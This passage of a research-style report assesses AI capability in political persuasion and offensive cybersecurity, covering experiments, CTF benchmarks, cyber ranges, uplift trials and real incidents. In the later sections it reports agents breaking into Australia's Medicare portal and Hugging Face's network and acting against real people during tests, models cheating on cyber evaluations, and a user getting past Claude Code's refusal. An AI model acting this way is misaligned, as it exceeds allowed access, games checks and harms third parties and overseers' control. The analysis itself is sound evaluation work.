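The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference between them to post-training. The reward-model result may matter more for the distribution of power, because using a reward model raised a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore do little to stop a determined group from obtaining persuasive AI. By comparison, fears about tailoring messages to each voter look exaggerated. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that customised messages were not clearly better than a generic one, though they found no clear gain from interaction either.

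The models were less accurate when they were more persuasive. Across all the conversations, 81% of their claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system combining every setting that increased persuasion would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, but that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

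The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A more likely explanation for the false claims is that a model pressed to produce many facts runs out of good ones.

Facts themselves may be less persuasive than the British data suggest. When Chen and colleagues reused the same fact-heavy instruction, it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0 but slightly increased Claude's and Grok's. In their transcripts, citing sources and numbers was not associated with attitude change. Urging people to act, for instance by signing a petition, had the strongest association, but models may make such appeals mainly to people they have already persuaded. Because the same instruction affected models differently, a campaign would have to retest its instructions on each new model.

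The format matters at least as much. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten divisive questions. Texts that GPT-4 had personalised for each reader worked no better than neutral ones, although GPT-4 had beaten human debaters when it had personal data and could answer back. But a small model trained on persuasive arguments outperformed the same model without that training by 0.30 standard deviations. Neither result is strong evidence about the models of late 2026, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the small model from 2024.

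Later models are probably somewhat more persuasive than the ones in these experiments, but general ability is a poor guide to how much. If the British trend held, a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only about 3 points. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* tested 24 models on 25,982 Americans and found that the persuasive gains from increasing model size shrank as models grew.

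### Votes, and what is left a month later

Opinions on student fees may be easier to change than loyalty to a candidate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether talking to a model could change people's support for a candidate during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. More than 5,800 people talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, according to the commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*.

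In the United States, people who had talked to the pro-Harris model were 3.1 points more likely to say they would vote for Kamala Harris than people who had talked to the pro-Trump model. The corresponding gap for Donald Trump was 2.2 points. The gaps were larger in Canada (8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre) and Poland (9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki).

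These figures compare two groups that models were persuading in opposite directions, so they overstate what one side could gain by itself. Among people who heard the case for Carney, the share intending to vote for him rose by 5.0 points. The equivalent rise for Harris was 2.1 points. Shifts of this size would still be very large in a close election if they held across the electorate and lasted until polling day.

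The persuasive effect of a conversation with an AI partly lasts. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that about a third of the shift in the American experiment survived several weeks. Because much of the effect fades, a campaign would need to repeat the conversation or hold it shortly before the vote.

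There is little evidence on behaviour. Lin and colleagues measured only how likely people said they were to vote. In the United States, each model raised that figure by about 2.5 points among supporters of its own candidate. In Canada, neither candidate's model had a significant effect on turnout intentions in the main condition. The quiz experiment is better evidence on behaviour because participants lost money when they followed Claude to a wrong answer, but people are easier to sway on a trivia question than on a vote or a purchase.

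Complaints to companies come closer to persuasion with real stakes. Dalmiere and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 780,000 consumer complaints, in which AI-generated texts got a favourable outcome 42.9% of the time and human-written ones 36.4%. The analysis was observational, so the difference may have arisen because people who used a chatbot had stronger cases or pursued them harder.

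### Attention

Nearly everyone in these experiments was paid to take part. In the election experiments, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to real politics. Hackenburg and colleagues consider attention a critical bottleneck, because long conversations full of information are the most persuasive but also the hardest to get people to sit through. Their participants stayed for seven turns on average when they could have left after two, which is some evidence that an AI can hold people's attention, although these participants had already set the time aside.

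When few voters respond, a campaign gains more from getting more people to talk to its chatbot than from using a more persuasive model. As a rough calculation, suppose a campaign sends a chatbot to every voter, 2% of them hold a proper conversation with it, each conversation moves opinion by 10 points, and 40% of that shift remains on polling day. The average shift across the electorate is 0.02 × 10 × 0.4, or 0.08 points. Doubling the model's persuasiveness would raise this to 0.16 points, whereas getting half of the voters to talk would raise it to 2 points. The 2% is invented, and the people who reply might well be those who already agree, but the order of importance is the same for any low figure.

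Reaching people is much easier for whoever controls a chatbot they already consult, because users come with their own questions and read the answers. Chen and colleagues warn that people increasingly treat AI systems as authorities on politics, and that someone who gained control of such a system could exploit this. The experiments are a better guide to this case than to unsolicited messages, although ordinary users do not expect the chatbot to try to persuade them, which could make them either less guarded or less engaged.

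The main protection against a slanted chatbot would be that people can quickly lose trust in it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. The quiz takers who grew wary of Claude fit the same pattern. A slanted chatbot would therefore risk losing influence every time someone exposed its slant, but one that was accurate on most subjects and slanted on a few would be much harder to catch.

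### Influence campaigns in the field

Real propagandists have to get people's attention without a survey company to supply listeners. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian campaigns, which combined ChatGPT with older methods (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026).

According to OpenAI, the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators also used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media appeared to attract little attention.

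The articles had outlets to distribute them, which the comments lacked. That is consistent with content competing for limited attention, but OpenAI's account does not separate ChatGPT's contribution from that of the older methods.

This is weak evidence on persuasion itself. An official denial shows that a claim spread, but not that anyone believed it, and there is no similar campaign run without AI to compare this one with. OpenAI can also report only the operators it caught on its own service, so a group running a small open model on its own computers would not appear.

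### Rating

AI systems should be rated "not fairly measured" against professional persuaders. In short written conversations with people who had agreed to listen, a 2024 model was more persuasive than ordinary people who were paid to succeed, and 2025 models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. These results make "below professionals" hard to defend for that task, but a higher rating would require a comparison with experienced canvassers or salespeople using the same chat window for the same few minutes. To measure persuasion of strangers who have not agreed to listen, researchers would also have to count everyone the persuader approached, including those who never replied, and check weeks later what they had done.

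## Finding and exploiting software flaws

Researchers have tested AI systems' hacking ability more often and more precisely than their ability to persuade, because a program can usually check within seconds whether an attack on another program worked. It is hard to prove that an argument changed someone's vote.

Attacking software takes two skills. The first is finding a flaw, or vulnerability, which is a way to make a program do something its makers did not intend. The second is building an exploit, an input or program that uses the flaw. Suppose a booking system reserves space for a 20-letter surname but never checks the length. Someone who notices the missing check in the code has found a flaw. Typing a longer name may only crash the system, so an attacker who wants other customers' records has to turn that crash into control over what the system does next. Modern software has several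 layers of protection against this. A defender can repair the flaw without building an exploit.

Models can be much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws in the Firefox web browser, but Anthropic reports that it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model from April 2026, and got 181 working exploits.

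### Capture the flag

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest, the organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, inside a deliberately weakened system, and players submit it to prove that their attack worked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a suite of 95 such tasks, according to The Decoder. The tasks are divided into four tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. The advanced tasks include working out what a program does without its source code and breaking badly designed encryption.

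No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that a year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on these tasks 73% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored 71.4% on expert tasks and 99% on practitioner tasks, so the practitioner tasks can no longer distinguish between the best models.

Scores on other tests rose just as steeply. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, reports in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that scores on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Cybench consists of 40 tasks from past public contests, and the solutions may be in a model's training data, so Irregular's private tasks are better evidence. On the hardest of those, models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late 2025.

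CTF tasks are still easier than real work in one respect, because the player knows there is a way in. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Cyber time horizons

AISI also calculates time horizons, but at an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

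In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to every 4.7 months since late 2024. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025, the faster pace would give about 40 minutes by April 2026. Mythos Preview far exceeded that. On every attempt, it solved all six of the tasks that take an expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the suite cannot show where either model would begin to fail. AISI does not know whether the two models mark a new, faster trend.

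Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used 291 tasks and ten professional security testers to measure AI models' 50% horizon in offensive cybersecurity, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with 50% success. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that this horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, and had reached about three hours with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex.

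An earlier study using the same method, Peters (2025), put the best models of mid-2025 at only six minutes. At one doubling every 5.7 months, the rise from six minutes to three hours would have taken more than two years, but it happened in less than one. Much of the jump probably came from changes in method, since the earlier study gave models a single attempt and relied heavily on AI-assisted guesses of how long people would take. But the earlier study found a similar doubling time of about five months, so, as with METR's horizons, the estimate of the growth rate was more robust than the estimate of the level.

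AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task, and Lyptus limited them to 2 million. Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads and writes. When Lyptus allowed 10 million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, a gain that would take about ten months at the trend rate. AISI keeps its limit low because without one the best models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. On its simulated company networks, which the next section covers, it allowed 100 million tokens and expected results to keep improving beyond that. A well-funded attacker would have no reason to stop at 2.5 million, so the published horizons understate what such an attacker could get from a model on tasks of this kind.

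### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) gathered the public evidence on whether Mythos Preview was really a leap or Anthropic had exaggerated. It mainly uses a cyber version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty from all the scores at once, so that models that took different tests can be compared on one scale.

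The cyber index uses about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build exploits. Epoch AI rescaled some of them because a perfect score was impossible. ExploitGym, for example, asks for one kind of attack on 898 real flaws, but estimates that only 60% to 70% of them allow it. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as full marks, so a raw score of 52% counts as 80%.

Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, but individual results also favor Mythos Preview. According to the review, some people had thought the two models were equal because they used results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and because several of the benchmarks they relied on were nearly saturated.

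The index provides little information about how well AI systems find flaws, because Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding them in source code. Assessing this ability therefore required field evidence.

### Project Glasswing

Most of that evidence comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. Epoch AI counted the publicly recorded high- or critical-severity flaws at 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

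The model's abilities may not fully explain the number of flaws found, because Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in free usage. Organisations that search their code much harder will find more flaws even with an old model. Separating the two effects would require giving an older model the same budget on the same code. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it unaided in a large codebase.

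Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new classes of flaw. The lead maintainer of curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than earlier tools. It found one low-severity flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

These judgements are compatible because Mozilla compared the model with people, while the curl maintainer compared it with other AI scanners, several of which had reportedly already scanned the code. A model can match elite researchers and still be only slightly better than its predecessors. Curl may also have had too few flaws left for even a perfect searcher to look impressive.

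Epoch AI concluded that the model's improvement in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. Skill at exploiting flaws helps with both, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. This saves a lot of human checking, which often limits how many reports a software team can handle.

### Models released since June 2026

The next big rise in measured ability came with GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, one way for a model to reach that level is to find unknown flaws (zero-days) in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, all without human help.

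Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Astra's training data might have included some of the answers, so OpenAI built a second test from recently disclosed flaws. During that test, the model found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted.

FrontierCyber, the most demanding outside test, gives a model a goal and current off-the-shelf software or hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

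| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the designers' predictions are only a rough guide to what is difficult for a model. Astra found zero-days in a widely deployed database and in mobile devices. It also broke into a common browser's JavaScript engine, but only with the browser's content sandbox, which confines damage, switched off. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's "Critical" rating, though a system can be well protected without having every defence.

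OpenAI then used an unreleased cyber model for the largest published search. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that one automated run on Linux, the operating system behind most of the world's servers, confirmed 948 flaws and wrote patches for them. Each flaw would let someone with a limited account on a machine take full control of it. Kovacs (2026) reports in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* that the agents built a working exploit for every one, at roughly $1,280 per flaw. That pays for about nine hours of work at the $143.61 an hour that METR assumed for human experts, and few professionals could find, prove and patch a new flaw of this kind in that time. However, the $1,280 excludes the cost of the engineers who built the system. OpenAI also reports that stronger models found more flaws, which is relevant to the question that Project Glasswing left open.

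Other developers' models are also finding flaws. The Chinese company Zhipu says its model GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). GLM-5.3 also beat leading American models on the CyberGym benchmark, but it did worse on other security tests, and Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of flaws fixed in each release of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000.

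Even so, no single model comes close to finding every flaw. The security company Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search the same three open-source projects. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that Echo cut their 446 findings to 121 distinct potential issues by removing duplicates, false alarms and the like. Of these, one appeared in all three models' results, 20 in two models' results and 100 in only one model's. The lists would have been nearly the same if each model had found nearly all the flaws, so the small overlap suggests that many remain for defenders or attackers to find.

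People with little skill can now use these abilities. Otto (2026), in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free models to find a critical flaw in six hours, in a plugin used by more than 40,000 websites. This is one case, but RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* found something similar in research with human participants. By handing the work to an agent, people without security expertise can now complete all the hard capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks that had defeated novices with eight hours and a chatbot from August 2025. Restricting access to the strongest models delays this spread by months at most. AISI found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks.

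### Against elite hackers

Contests that humans and AI systems both enter give the most direct comparison, and the results changed quickly.

| Contest | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box, AI vs Human | March 2025 | Claude solved 19 of 20 challenges and came 30th of 161 teams |
| PlaidCTF | April 2025 | Claude solved nothing |
| DEF CON qualifier | April 2025 | Claude solved nothing |
| Airbnb's invitational | June 2025 | Claude solved 15 of 30 and came 39th of about 180 |
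| Hack The Box, NeuroGrid | November 2025 | The best AI-augmented team solved 32 of 36; one human team solved all 36 |
| A live onsite contest | Published February 2026 | Autonomous agents beat most human teams and came second overall |

Anthropic entered Claude in the first four competitions. Claude solved no challenges at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, which attract some of the world's best teams, so models were still far from the top in early 2025. At Airbnb's contest, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, but only two more in the next two days. Anthropic found that when Claude could solve a problem, it was at least as fast as elite teams.

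Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* has the fullest comparison, from the NeuroGrid competition. Across the whole field, AI-augmented teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams, but in the top 5% the ratio fell to 1.69. The best AI-augmented teams also worked three to four times as fast. Those teams included people, so the results do not show what the models could have done alone. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports a live contest in which agents worked on new challenges without human help, but with 95 human participants, it may not have drawn many of the world's best.

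Bug-bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, test the same skills on real products. By late 2025 the security company XBOW reported that its agent had reached first place on the leaderboard of HackerOne, a bug-bounty platform long dominated by human experts. However, reputation on such a platform grows with each report, so an agent that can examine many products at once could overtake a more skilled person who examines one.

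In August 2025, seven teams entered automated systems in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military research agency DARPA. The systems had to find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the systems found 54 of 70 known flaws and patched 43, at about $152 per successful task. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. The contest is better evidence of low cost than of parity with elite hackers, because no human team searched the same code and language models accounted for less than a quarter of the spending.

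### Ratings

Frontier AI systems are rated "level with professionals" at finding flaws in source code. The bug-bounty result supports that rating, and Mozilla's judgement points to a higher one. But none of these tests gave elite researchers and a frontier model the same code, time and budget. The largest searches also succeeded partly through volume.

AI systems are rated "level with the best individuals" at exploiting flaws in contest problems, where AI entrants were already finishing among the top teams before much stronger models arrived. Their ability to exploit fully hardened products is rated "not fairly measured". Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview combined four flaws into an attack that got through a browser's protective barriers, while Irregular found that Astra failed against its hardest targets. Neither company reported how skilled people would have done on the same targets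 with the same resources.

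## Carrying out whole cyberattacks

Breaking into one program is usually only a step toward an attacker's goal. Someone who wants a company's research files has to study the target, get a foothold in its network, obtain passwords or other credentials, move from machine to machine and copy the files out. An operation is the whole chain of steps from first access to the goal. Booz Allen, a consultancy with a commercial interest in the subject, divides it into seven stages in its report *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). Most steps depend on earlier ones, so an attacker who gets stuck at one may never reach the rest.

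This is why an agent that is good at single steps may still fail at whole operations. Suppose an operation has 32 steps and an agent succeeds at each on 80% of its tries. With one try per step, it would finish fewer than one operation in a thousand (0.8³²). With three tries per step, it would pass each step 99.2% of the time and finish about 77% of operations. A mediocre agent can therefore complete a long operation if it can retry failed steps without consequence, while a much better one will usually fail if any mistake ends the attempt. The example is generous because it treats the tries as independent, and an agent that has misunderstood a system may well fail in the same way three times.

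An operation also involves work that single tasks leave out. A player in a capture-the-flag contest knows which system to attack, but an agent on a network has to decide which machines are worth attacking, remember what it learned hours earlier and recognise when an approach won't work.

### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent can attempt a whole operation. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a small corporate network, with about 20 machines in four sections. The Decoder explains that the agent starts without credentials and has to reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. A second range, "Cooling Tower", involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In both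 ranges, the attacker starts with access to the network.

AISI later built harder ranges. The hardest, "Zero Energy", imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers of the two earlier ranges planted weaknesses in them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy's designers instead strengthened the security controls and planted no route in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build the range and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

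| Range | Model | Complete operations |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first test | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

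In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. In that first test it averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower at first, but AISI notes that it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, so chance alone could explain the rise from three completions to six. A real improvement is still likely, because Epoch AI reports that the later version of Mythos Preview was much stronger. The Zero Energy results are less uncertain. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true rate from about 74% to 100%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, never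 succeeded.

Models do better with larger token budgets, and they were still making progress on The Last Ones when they reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. A run of that size cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. METR assumed a rate of $143.61 an hour for human experts. At that rate, 20 hours of work would cost about $2,870, enough to pay for more than thirty such runs, and an attacker may need only one to succeed.

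According to Constantin, GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The models' methods may matter more than their speed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) relays AISI's finding that both Astra models did "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. An agent that can do this depends less on the target having a familiar weakness.

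A configuration error made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended by letting the models reach more of the internal systems at the start, although they still had no credentials. The result is therefore better evidence about taking over a network from inside than about breaking into one. AISI plans to test the two separately. The models had no internet access, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit what the public versions will do.

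### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no defenders, few defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alert. Zero Energy has automated security controls but, as Thesis9 points out, no security team watching and responding. It is also smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. Without them, an intruder has fewer possible ways in but also less clutter to search through.

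Defenders matter so much because the attacker's risk of being caught accumulates with each step. If each of 32 steps carried a 5% chance of an alert that led to the attacker's removal, only about 19% of operations would avoid removal. Retries, which make unguarded ranges easier, would lower that figure further. However, an agent's speed could partly make up for poor stealth. A five-hour operation might be over before a security team that works office hours has read the first alert.

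These gaps make a comparison with elite hacking teams almost impossible. Many competent professionals could presumably take over a small, unguarded network, so success there doesn't show whether an attacker is elite or merely competent. The best teams can stay hidden from people who are looking for them and keep their access for months. AISI says Zero Energy doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep access or do real damage on a live network.

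The figures for human completion times are weak too. The 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate, not a measurement. AISI took five months to build the Zero Energy network, and some coverage contrasted that with the model's five hours as if it were the time humans needed for the attack.

### Help for novices

Uplift differs from an agent's ability to complete an operation alone, because it also depends on whether the user can ask for the right thing, notice errors and act on the answers.

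The largest experiment on uplift is a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, a research institute. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, in which 157 people were given a series of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half of them could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The challenges formed three attack chains, and the trial mainly measured how many people completed a whole chain.

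Most differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical backgrounds. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain, which suggests the models mainly helped them get started.

The trial does not rule out substantial uplift. If its participants had been split evenly into four groups, novices and technical people with and without AI, each group would have had about 39 members, and chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 20 points. Safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI access had requests refused, and 40% of those refused needed at least three follow-ups.

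RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Researchers rather than novices ran the agent, but their instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process hung. It is therefore reasonable to infer that novices who can install the software could do the same, though the follow-up did not test this. At least one challenge may have been easier because one model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target.

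The follow-up used newer models and had them act directly instead of advising a person, so it can't show which change mattered more. The second change probably explains much of the difference in results, because an agent carries out the steps that a novice using a chatbot would still have to do.

Who gains most from AI therefore depends on how they use it. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the security company CrowdStrike's judgement that moderately skilled groups benefit most. They can recognise a model's mistakes, which novices often miss, and they previously lacked the staff to work at scale. That judgement would fit less well if agents became reliable enough for novices to use without checking their work.

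### Real operations

Published accounts of real attacks rarely give enough detail to measure what AI contributed. They do show how much direction humans gave, which varied widely.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign. CSIS says a Chinese state-sponsored group was probably behind it. An AI agent reportedly did most of the tasks, from studying targets to copying out data, and Booz Allen describes the campaign as "almost entirely" the work of AI. Both descriptions concern the share of tasks, which is an uncertain guide to how much AI contributed to the campaign. Scanning a hundred machines may count as a hundred tasks, while choosing whom to spy on counts as one.

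AI had a smaller role in the breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, where a person directed every stage. According to CSIS, this operator was already skilled and used Claude Code and ChatGPT to examine hundreds of servers and develop attacks faster. Claude Code refused at first, but the operator got past this and was attacking live systems within 40 minutes. The tools let one person do what might otherwise have taken a team.

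AI's role in the largest theft is disputed. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, and The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation had found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool was Binance's own, that it was the only new element, and that the other steps needed no AI. If Segal is right, the theft shows that attackers can get in through a company's own AI, but it is not evidence that AI can carry out such a theft.

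In other cases, nobody seems to have wanted an attack. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected. The government did not hear from OpenAI until September, and the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

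The agent apparently decided to break into the portal and carried out the breach itself. But the published accounts do not establish how well the portal was protected, so the breach is stronger evidence of a failure to control the agent than of exceptional hacking ability.

Some tests have also affected real systems and people. Booz Allen describes a July 2026 incident in which a model found new flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into the live network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, AISI disclosed that agents it had given internet access for a cyber test took sustained action against real people in a few runs. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) identifies the agents as Anthropic and OpenAI models. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous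 capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing was able to resume around the start of October, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring.

CSIS called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational" when Mythos Preview was new. The Hugging Face intrusion shows that this understates what AI systems can do. It may still roughly describe how far criminals and spies have got, since the clearest cases of autonomous intrusion come from AI developers and testers, who have the strongest models and can run them without safeguards.

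### How far open-weight models lag

Safeguards and account bans work only if the developer keeps the model on its own computers. Users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and run it where nobody is monitoring. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is therefore roughly the time defenders have to prepare.

In July 2026, AISI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The lag was longer for operations than for single tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on self-contained tasks. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6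 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has few ranges.

Another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, was behind the newest frontier models that month. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with AISI's American counterpart, found it significantly weaker than them at developing exploits and on The Last Ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3's successor, whose weights Moonshot published in November, matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new and better-protected ranges. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

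If a lag of 4 to 7 months also applied to GPT-6 Astra, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. This is an extrapolation. AISI cautioned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps of spring 2026, although K3.1 Pro's result suggests that they can.

### The defenders' response

Defenders have used the same models, mainly to find and fix flaws. In November 2026, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. But *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not seen a matching increase in attackers exploiting flaws.

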